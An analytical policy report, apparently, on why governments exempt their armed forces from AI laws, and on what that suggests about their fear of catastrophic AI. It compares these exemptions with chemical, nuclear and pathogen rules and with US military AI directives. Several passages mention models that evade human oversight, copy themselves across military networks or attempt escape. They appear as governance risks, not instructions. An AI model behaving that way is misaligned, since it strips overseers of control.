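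Negotiators reached a deal between 6 and 8 December 2023. The governments got their full national-security exclusion, but the word "exclusively", which the Council had removed, returned to the text. Agence Europe called the outcome a victory for the Council on security issues, and CEPA, a think tank, reported that governments led by France had insisted on a broad military exemption. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a presidency note from January, states that the recital explaining the exclusion kept the Council's wording. The Act's preamble therefore gives the governments' reasons for the exclusion, which Parliament accepted but did not write.

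### France and the surveillance powers

The published papers give little indication of how hard each government pushed. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on interviews with people present at the negotiations. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. A source in the Parliament told the journalists that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

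According to the journalists, the governments mainly wanted to protect their use of surveillance. France wanted all its authorities, not only its armed forces, to be able to use AI surveillance in public places when national security required it. The journalists warn that police could use the exemption to monitor climate or political protests.

The same documents cover disputes about policing that were separate from the military and national-security exclusion. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban on live biometric identification. Spain defended software that predicts crime. France asked to keep the ability to search for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It also warned that companies might move abroad if the law was too strict. These positions show what several of the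 same governments cared about at the time, but they are only indirect evidence of why those governments wanted the exclusion.

As with the ePrivacy wording, a government's wish to protect its surveillance powers is weak evidence about whether it fears catastrophic AI capabilities. The journalists were also investigating surveillance, so they had little reason to report anything the ambassadors may have said about other dangers.

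The timing makes the exclusion even weaker evidence of how governments viewed catastrophic AI risk. Governments sent their written comments in autumn 2021, and France made its "at all costs" statement twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council and Parliament agreed on the rules for models with systemic risk only at the end of 2023. Governments therefore made most of their case for the exclusion before the Act had any rules aimed at catastrophic capabilities.

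The sequence may also explain why the military and national-security exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. The Spanish presidency's note of November 2023 shows that negotiators had already changed one of the research exclusions from "AI systems" to "AI systems and models". The military and national-security clause was still in dispute and kept the older term. The omission therefore seems more likely to be a drafting slip than a decision to regulate military models, although negotiators still had time to correct it.

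### The campaign against the exclusion

Civil-society groups began objecting while the Council was still working on its position. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and endorsed by seven other organisations, mainly argues that the Act would not dictate states' security policy and would only require their AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure and to work as specified. The paper warns that excluding national security would allow unreliable systems into the settings where mistakes matter most, and that governments could revive a banned practice by giving it a security purpose.

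The paper also questions whether anyone can identify a national-security system in advance. Its example is Pegasus, spyware that its maker nominally sold for national security but authorities allegedly also used for ordinary law enforcement. "Military purposes" is similarly unclear, since an army might use face and emotion recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission.

In a later open letter, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, more than 60 organisations asked legislators to reject the Council's national-security amendment. They accepted that security could sometimes justify an exception but wanted each case assessed individually. They pointed out that some member states had used Pegasus to spy on journalists, civil society and opposition politicians.

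The governments' strongest reply is about sovereignty. Voters hold national governments responsible for preventing attacks, and an intelligence service can't easily let a civilian regulator inspect its tools. This is a good reason to protect secrets, but it does not by itself justify excluding whole systems. In its comments, Denmark made separate requests for the exclusion and for a right to withhold sensitive information. The second request alone would have met much of the concern about secrecy.

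Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions and laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less confident because oversight usually begins only after a violation. Neither was discussing AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe, for which a remedy after the event would help little.

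The campaigners mostly did not challenge the military exclusion. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's proposed amendment would still have excluded military and defence operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), an article by the same group published by EDRi, did warn of a "huge regulatory gap" if lawmakers left out military, defence and national-security AI. But the main campaign was about surveillance and rights, so governments rarely had to explain why they would not accept safety rules for their armies.

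### California's concession to opponents

*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the exclusion of lawful federal activity among changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. In the same round, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies send their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

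The analysis does not record who asked for the federal exclusion or why. The registered opponents were business groups and included no federal agency. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations did not mention federal activity in their letter, but they were responding to the amended bill and had no reason to repeat any request that legislators had already granted. Companies that sell to the Pentagon may have wanted to avoid assessing the risks of its operations, although the analysis contains no direct evidence of this.

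SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, had failed a year earlier. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A first offence could have cost a company up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. But in his veto message, he also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the technology's national-security implications.

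Newsom therefore did not think the whole subject was outside the state's authority, and the exclusion in SB 53 looks more like one of the concessions made to pass a law after the veto. Legislators granted it together with an exemption for falls in share prices, which has nothing to do with military power. This history is better evidence of what was needed to pass a bill than of anyone's beliefs about the Pentagon.

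The committee did take catastrophic AI capabilities seriously. Its analysis describes an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and the system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. The analysis also discusses models that evade human oversight and warns of state-backed attackers. It doesn't address what might happen if an American agency lost control of a model or misused one.

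### China's two drafts

China's regulators published their draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final version three months later. The draft already applied only to services for the public in mainland China, so it did not cover an army's internal use of AI. The revision was mainly a concession to civilian developers.

The draft covered the research and development of generative AI products as well as their use, if the purpose was to serve the public. It was unclear whether this included models that had not yet been released. The final text dropped research and development from this provision and added the paragraph that excludes organisations offering nothing to the public. The regulators had thus considered unreleased models and chosen the narrower scope, so the omission of private laboratories is somewhat stronger evidence of the government's priorities than if nobody had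 raised the question.

The official explanation is in the final text, which promises to give equal weight to development and security and to encourage innovation. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also joined the regulators issuing the rules. Commentators at the time mostly saw the changes as a response to companies and scholars who feared that strict rules would hold back Chinese AI.

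### The debate missing from the records

None of these records shows a legislature debating whether to cover its own state's catastrophic AI capabilities and then refusing to do so. The closest case is Malta's 2021 comment, in which Malta wanted the EU Act to cover military systems and to allow exemptions only after a public consultation and impact assessments. But Malta's stated concern was human rights, and no published paper explains why the other governments did not take up its proposal. Poland seems to have wanted the exclusion to end where a military system affected civilians, though its English is unclear.

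The silence is partly due to the choice of forum. In the Council, the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society examined the Act. Slovenia's progress report describes a special workshop on justice and home affairs, which followed a discussion among interior and justice ministers, but no equivalent for defence. An official who feared that a military model might escape control would probably have raised this in a defence ministry rather than in a meeting about the rules for selling software.

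Suppose that a government with this fear had a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it in such a forum, and that a government without the fear would never mention it. An observer who initially thought it 40% likely that the government had the fear would then lower that estimate to only 37.5% if the government did not mention it.

The records are also incomplete. Investigate Europe's documents are leaks that journalists selected and summarised, and the Council redacted parts of the governments' comments before publishing them. In the comments on the military exclusion, one redaction falls between Spain's and Sweden's. The Council listed the governments in a fixed order, and only France comes between those two.

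## Comparison with other hazardous technologies and other countries' AI laws

The worked example assumed that 90% of governments that feared catastrophic AI would still exempt their armies. Nuclear, chemical and biological rules offer a way to check that figure, because governments clearly fear a reactor meltdown or the escape of a deadly pathogen. The more often governments exempt their own forces from those rules, the less suspicious an exemption for AI is.

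### Chemical accidents

The EU's current rules on major chemical accidents, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), require operators of sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to prevent accidents and prepare for them, but exclude "military establishments, installations or storage facilities". The directive is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town near which a factory released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, in 1976. According to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), the 1996 version also left out military establishments. A 2003 amendment brought more sites under the rules but kept the military exclusion.

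Legislators can't have believed that military storage was safe. On 11 July 2011, confiscated explosives blew up at a naval base in Cyprus, an EU member state, killing 13 people and wrecking the island's largest power station. The EU adopted Seveso III less than a year later and still excluded military storage. The directive's preamble calls for other EU or national law to provide equivalent safety for the excluded industrial activities, but gives no specific reason for excluding military sites.

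The United States, by contrast, applies its rules on the same hazard to military bases. Under the Clean Air Act, sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must work out what a worst-case release would do and plan for it. Bases can withhold classified information, and the president can exempt particular facilities for up to two years at a time. The difference more likely comes from how each system divides power between civilian regulators and the armed forces than from Americans fearing these chemicals more than Europeans do.

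### Reactors and radioactive waste

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 established European cooperation on nuclear energy. Article 37 requires member states to send the European Commission general data on their plans to dispose of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. From 1962 to 1996, Britain's Ministry of Defence ran a small reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, for research and for training submarine crews. Britain did not send the Commission the data on waste from dismantling the reactor, and the Commission took Britain to court.

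In the European Court of Justice's *Case C-61/03*, the Commission argued that protecting people from radiation was an "indivisible objective" and so had to cover military sources, according to the case summary. The argument from AI exemptions uses the same reasoning, that a danger does not depend on who owns its source. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, sided with the Commission but made an exception for essential national-security interests, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

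The Court ruled for Britain in 2005. It noted that the states that signed the Euratom Treaty had signed the treaty creating the European Economic Community on the same day, and that only the EEC treaty contained exceptions to protect national defence. The Court concluded that the signatories had never meant the Euratom Treaty to cover military activities, since they would otherwise have protected their defence interests in it too. A survey that counted only written exemptions would therefore wrongly list the Euratom Treaty as applying to the military.

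While Britain was resisting European supervision, it still regulated some of its military waste itself. Estates Gazette describes a case in which the company that managed the country's atomic weapons sites had to apply to the civilian Environment Agency for permission to dispose of radioactive waste, even though all the work there was for defence. Someone who looked only at the Jason case would have underestimated how strictly Britain treated the hazard.

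The texts of two later treaties exclude military programmes. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which followed the Chernobyl disaster, recognises that accidents can affect other countries but covers only a "land-based civil nuclear power plant". The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), a report to the president recommending ratification, explains that civilian power plants pose the greatest safety risk because they contain the most energy and radioactive material. The treaty also excludes civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants, so deference to the military does not fully explain its limited scope.

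The *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997), which also covers radioactive waste, excludes fuel and waste within military programmes unless a state chooses to include them. But its preamble states that this material "should be managed in accordance with the objectives stated in this Convention". The convention thus exempts military material while acknowledging its danger, a combination that would be unlikely if the commercial-harm reading were correct. The preamble to the EU AI Act has no equivalent statement that armies should pursue the Act's safety aims.

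American law separates civilian and military reactors too. Companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a civilian agency, to run a reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* exempts the Pentagon and its contractors from this rule for military reactors. Ponangi and Haemer (2026), in *Defense nuclear reactors and grid sales*, trace this arrangement to the years after the Second World War, when Congress moved atomic energy from military to civilian control. In 1954, Congress decided that military departments should control some uses and let the president determine which.

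Congress knew that a military reactor could be dangerous, and in 1961 a small army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The exemption survived, but military reactors have strict rules of their own, which fits the separate-rules reading. A single office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the design, operation and safety of the reactors in American warships, and its director serves for eight years, much longer than most military appointments.

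The armed forces can also choose civilian licensing. Ponangi and Haemer describe a small reactor planned for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska that would supply about 5 megawatts of electricity. A private company will own and run it, and the Air Force has decided that the NRC should license it. The reason is not entirely clear from public documents, but a 2018 law had called for a "licensed" reactor at a military site. Civilian inspectors can evidently oversee a reactor that serves a military customer when it does ordinary work such as supplying electricity.

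### The gap for submarine fuel

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts material to a bomb. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from the normal checks for a military purpose other than weapons, which in practice means fuel for submarines. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in weapons.

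This gap is striking because American and British submarines run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb. Australia's embassy and UN mission in Vienna has pointed out that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. Navies also have a strong interest in hiding their fuel designs from inspectors. But the treaty's purpose was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, so the gap cannot mean that its drafters did not care about bomb material.

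Australia and South Korea are now trying to use Article 14. Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, and its June update to the IAEA's board, *Agenda item 11* (2026), said that talks on an arrangement were still under way. South Korea told the agency in September that it wanted to begin similar talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November, China objected to how the Korean case was proceeding, and the United States replied that the IAEA had the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026)). China and Russia have also criticised the Australian plan, and InDepthNews reports that they and some other states fear a "loophole".

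### Rules that bind the armed forces

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. It is run by two civilian agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. Laboratories must register, submit to inspections, have their staff screened and report any theft, loss or release. The regulations define an "entity" to include federal agencies, so they apply to the army's laboratories. New York's AI law excludes government agencies by limiting "person" to nongovernmental organisations.

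Congress gave the programme its present form in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators and killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, so a law that excluded government laboratories would clearly have left out a plausible source of the danger.

The programme has had mixed success with the army. In May 2015, the Pentagon discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax. Its staff had irradiated the spores to kill them, but some survived. Between 2004 and 2015, the site made 575 such shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world. The army was subject to the rules throughout, so a law that covers the armed forces does not necessarily make them safe.

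In 2019, the CDC suspended research on select agents at USAMRIID, the army's biodefence institute, after inspectors found problems with its system for decontaminating waste water and found that some staff were not following containment procedures. Some work resumed that November, and the institute returned to full operation the following spring. The CDC cited national security when it declined to publish details of the decision. It had stopped military work without revealing military secrets, which defenders of blanket exemptions tend to treat as impossible.

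Two arms-control treaties go further and ban entire military programmes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans the use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their existing weapons under international inspection. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it.

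These treaties bind their members' own armies, but they do not show that the members feared the weapons no matter who held them. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty banning such weapons existed. His advisers doubted that the weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal and worried that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. A state may therefore give up a weapon mainly to keep it from others, as the wrong-hands reading would predict. A state could have the same motive for passing an AI law that covered its army, so such a law would be weaker evidence than it first appears that the state fears AI even in its own hands.

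### AI laws in other countries

The AI laws of South Korea, Italy and Vietnam are useful comparisons because they come from national parliaments with authority over their own armies. A lack of power over the military therefore cannot explain the exemptions in these laws.

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify. The act also places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, among the places it studied, which regulate AI but host no developer of frontier models, only South Korea and the EU used a capability trigger to define which general-purpose models they covered. Both laws exempt military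 AI. South Korea also borders a nuclear-armed rival, so its government would have had a strong reason to exempt its army even if it feared its own use of the technology.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 excludes the defence work of the armed forces and the national-security work of the intelligence services, among others, but still requires them to respect constitutional rights. The AI Act had left defence to the member states, and Italy then wrote its own exemption. Italy had also supported France's campaign for the exclusion in Brussels, so the two exemptions are probably connected.

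Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, excludes AI used only for defence, security or cryptographic work. Brazil's bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 but which had not become law by the end of July 2026, excludes systems used solely for national defence. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, but unless courts interpreted the exclusion narrowly, the ban might not apply to the military, which is the body most likely to want them.

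The South Korean, Vietnamese and Brazilian texts all exempt AI only if its sole purpose is military or security-related, much as the EU Act does. Drafters may have borrowed this condition from the EU or from one another, in which case the clauses are not independent evidence of each state's intentions.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The article excludes defence from the convention altogether.

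The draft explanatory report to the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the reasons for these exemptions. The defence exemption copies a sentence from the organisation's founding Statute, which places defence outside its work. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025), a proposal on the EU's participation in the convention, gives the same explanation. On national security, the report says that human-rights treaties still apply, so measures that interfere with rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ordinary police work remains covered, as do dual-use systems when they serve other purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption", because it applies whatever kind of body carries out the work.

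The appeal to the Statute is a form of the no-power reading, but it does not fully explain the exemption, because the European Convention on Human Rights also came from the Council of Europe and its court has ruled on the conduct of soldiers. The AI convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The middle-powers study found that the convention mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction, so states that exempted their armies from it did not exempt them from any rule specifically about catastrophe.

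The same is true of most AI rules in the study's twenty jurisdictions. The study found that exemptions like the EU's recur across the sample, but did not count them because so many military rules are unpublished. Only 22% of the civilian provisions it counted were in binding law. Bans on particular uses were far more common than bans on what a system can do, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. A government that feared catastrophic AI capabilities would therefore have gained little by applying such laws to its army.

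### How common exemptions are

| Rule | Hazard | Does it cover the state's own armed forces? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Seveso III Directive | Chemical accidents | No | None stated for armies |
| US chemical accident rules | Chemical accidents | Yes, but the president can exempt a facility | Federal sites must generally obey air pollution law |
| Euratom Treaty | Radioactive contamination | No, as the Court interpreted it | The treaty's peaceful purpose |
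| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Reactor accidents | No | Civilian plants pose the greatest risk |
| Joint Convention on spent fuel and waste | Radioactive contamination | Only if the state chooses | Left to each state, which should pursue the same aims |
| US reactor licensing | Reactor accidents | No | Military control of military uses |
| IAEA safeguards | Spread of nuclear weapons | Partly, with a gap for submarine fuel | The NPT permits naval propulsion |
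| US Federal Select Agent Program | Escape or theft of pathogens | Yes | Government laboratories hold the same pathogens |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ warfare | Yes | Mutual ban on weapons of limited military value |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical warfare | Yes | Mutual ban with inspections |
| South Korea's AI act | Harms from AI, including very large models | No | None stated in the clause |
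| Italy's AI law | Harms from AI | No | None stated in the clause |
| Vietnam's AI law | Harms from AI | No | None stated in the clause |
| Brazil's AI bill | Harms from AI | No, for systems used solely for defence | None stated in the clause |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Harm to rights and democracy | No | The organisation's Statute excludes defence |

Seven of the laws and agreements compared here are safety rules for hazards that governments certainly fear, and five of those seven exempt the armed forces. The count excludes the AI laws because whether the governments that passed them fear AI is the point in dispute. It also excludes the weapons treaties and safeguards because they govern what states themselves may do, whereas AI laws mainly regulate companies.

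A rate of five in seven, or 71%, is lower than the 90% in the worked example. If the example's other figures stay the same, the likelihood ratio is about 0.73, and an exemption lowers the observer's belief that a government fears catastrophic AI from 0.40 to 0.33, rather than to 0.38. However, four of the five exemptions are nuclear and share much of their history. If we count them as one, the rate is two in four, which lowers the ratio to about 0.51 and the belief to 0.25. In that case, an exemption is real evidence that a government doesn't fear catastrophic AI, though far from proof.

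### Are the cases hand-picked?

These rates depend on which examples are chosen. The list favours famous treaties and scandals, and examples from Europe and the United States. Adding more nuclear agreements would raise the share of exemptions, while adding American environmental laws would lower it, because laws such as the main one on hazardous waste also apply to military bases unless the president exempts them. A rate based on seven rules is only a rough check on the assumption of 90%.

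Comparing each government's AI rules with how it usually legislates is more informative. China's Nuclear Safety Law of 2017 and Biosecurity Law of 2020 both leave military activities to separate rules that the Central Military Commission has a role in making, and both require those rules to follow the principles of the civilian law. Chinese leaders clearly fear epidemics, so the army's absence from the generative AI rules fits their normal practice and is almost no evidence of how much they fear AI. The generative AI rules also lack any similar instruction to the Commission, which is slightly stronger evidence, although those rules are mainly about public content.

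The EU also usually exempts armies, as in Seveso III. But REACH, its main regulation on chemicals, has no general military exclusion and only lets member states exempt particular substances when their defence requires it. REACH rests on the EU's power over the internal market, which is also the main legal basis of the AI Act. The EU could therefore probably have written a narrower exemption for AI products that armies buy, which counts against the view that it exempted them because it lacked the power to regulate them. However, REACH mostly deals with gradual harm to health and the environment, so it doesn't show that the EU regulates armies when it fears a catastrophe.

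American practice is the most varied of the three, so a federal AI exemption would be the most informative. If Congress required companies to secure and test their most capable models but exempted the Pentagon, an observer could fairly ask why it had treated AI differently from anthrax. Congress has not yet imposed such requirements on companies.

### Why some rules cover armies

Whether a rule is meant to prevent accidents or restrict deliberate use partly explains whether governments apply it to their militaries. The Select Agent Program controls how an army laboratory stores a pathogen but does not forbid research on defending soldiers against it, so it interferes little with the army's work. However, military reactors and ammunition stores can also have accidents, and governments exempt many of them from civilian rules.

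Secrecy is a better explanation for submarines, where an inspector who measured the fuel could learn about the reactor's design. It does not explain why the EU excludes ordinary military fuel depots, whose contents are not secret. The biodefence case also shows that a regulator can inspect a secret site and keep its findings from the public.

Military value seems to matter most. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they thought they had little use for them, but kept nuclear submarines. States can accept a larger sacrifice when their rivals make it too, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because each member knows that inspectors are checking its rivals. In most cases where rules cover the armed forces, they either restrict the forces little or place the same restrictions on their rivals.

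AI has high military value, and no treaty yet gives states a reliable way to check one another's military models. The closest comparison for limits on how armies use AI is naval nuclear propulsion, and even a government that feared AI would probably insist on an exemption. Preventing loss of control is more like containing a pathogen. A civilian inspector could check who has access to a model, whether its operators can shut it down and whether they have tested it for attempts to escape, without learning which targets it will help to choose.

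The comparison with pathogens has limits. A safety test can reveal what a military model can do, which is often secret, and a failed test could delay a weapon. Software is also easier to copy than a vial of anthrax, so an inspector could be less sure of having seen everything. Still, a government that feared losing control of its own models would have a precedent for civilian oversight of the armed forces. An exemption from even containment rules is therefore better evidence of complacency than one that covers only military uses.

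## What governments require of their own military AI and how they use it

A government that exempts its armed forces from an AI law may still restrain them through military orders, budget laws and contracts, as the separate-rules reading predicts. The United States publishes more of these rules than China or most European countries, so the reading is easiest to test there. A rule supports the reading only if it deals with catastrophic capability, not just reliability or lawful use.

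### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to release a group of drones and for how long.

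Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship are exempt. All weapons under the directive must pass realistic tests, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour, and any later changes must also be tested. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off.

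These rules address one form of loss of control, in which a weapon attacks people nobody meant to attack. They do not address the form that worries most people who write about catastrophic AI. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and everything that is not a weapon, so it would not cover a language model that copied itself across military networks. It also defines safety in relation to the mission, since minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

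Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. The Pentagon may have avoided building such weapons or designed them to fit the exceptions. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review, but not the testing. Congress later addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

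### The October 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for separate rules on military and intelligence uses, which came a year later in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). The memorandum directed the civilian AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously itself, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The NSA and the Department of Energy were to develop their own tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

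Most of this testing concerned what outsiders might do with a company's model, as the wrong-hands reading predicts. Responsibility for evaluating models that the government wanted for national-security work lay with the agencies that would use them, not with the institute. Federal agencies that trained models largely on biological or chemical data had to adopt the institute's safety guidance, where feasible, if they made those models public. A military laboratory that kept such a model to itself had no such duty, although the model would be just as capable.

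The memorandum also directed officials to make sure that nobody mistook tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities for weapons development. Testers have to get a model to try designing a pathogen to measure how well it can do so, and a rival who learned of the test might not believe that its purpose was safety.

On the same day, the administration issued a framework for the government's own use of AI, which the archive AGORA lists as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Most of the uses it prohibited were banned to protect rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising free speech. Another ban stopped agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge. A further ban stopped them from removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to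 a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The framework also listed "high-impact" uses that agencies could continue under stricter conditions. These included work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone might unintentionally turn into a weapon. They also included malicious software that rewrites its own code or spreads without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended results. Before using AI for such work, an agency had to assess how the system might fail and test it in realistic conditions. Reviewers who had not helped build the system also had to evaluate it where practicable. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

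This is the strongest support for the separate-rules reading in the published American rules. A biology model counted as high-impact even when loyal scientists used it for an authorised purpose, so the rule can't have come only from fear of terrorists or rivals. But Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out that the framework regulated sensitive uses without banning them, and that agencies could waive some or all of the safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver for up to a year at a time if a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Senior officials would learn of each waiver within days, but the public would see only yearly totals.

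### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

The framework lasted less than twenty months. On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The order blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the order only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

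The new memorandum requires national-security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. This requirement is broader than the framework in one respect, because it applies to every system, not just high-impact ones. Taken literally, it would rule out a model that could evade its operators. But the public text doesn't specify how agencies should test for this, or what result would oblige them to stop.

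| System | Directive 3000.09 | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that chooses its own targets | Testing, a way to switch it off and usually senior approval | Left to the directive | Orders a new version of the directive |
| A model that helps military scientists handle dangerous pathogens | Not covered | Risk assessment, realistic tests and, where practicable, independent review | Must be reliable and controllable |
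| Malware that rewrites itself and spreads on its own | Excluded as a cyber capability | The same safeguards as for pathogens | Must be reliable and controllable |
| A system that advises the president on launching nuclear weapons | No specific rule | A human must stay "in the loop" | No specific rule |

Control in the memorandum also means that agencies must ensure no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to insist on this, because it can't risk a supplier switching off its software during a battle. But a developer is often the first to discover that its model behaves dangerously, and under this rule it could not withdraw the model unless the government agreed that there was a problem.

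The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Within a week of the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to ask how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision. Further rules on national-security systems and a classified annex were also due on 3 September, and standard testing methods a month later.

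### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make some of these rules harder to reverse. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write the directive's principle of human judgment and its review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how systems chose their targets, and collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

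The draft would also prohibit AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The House committee's version leaves the Pentagon more discretion, mostly requiring it to update its own directive. In late October, when neither version was law, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include robust safeguards.

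The Senate text is evidence that legislators of both parties worry about losing control of weapons, since the Republican majority accepted a draft that came largely from two Democrats. The text would be a more credible commitment than a presidential memorandum because a new president could not revoke it alone. But apart from nuclear launch, it is about ordinary weapons, and the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

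### NATO and Europe

European rules use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares several of them. Britain's defence ministry has required "appropriate human oversight" since November 2024. NATO's 2021 AI principles, which the alliance revisited in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". They also include "governability", the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. This covers some loss of control in systems already in use, but the principles have no legal force and set no limit on a military model's capabilities.

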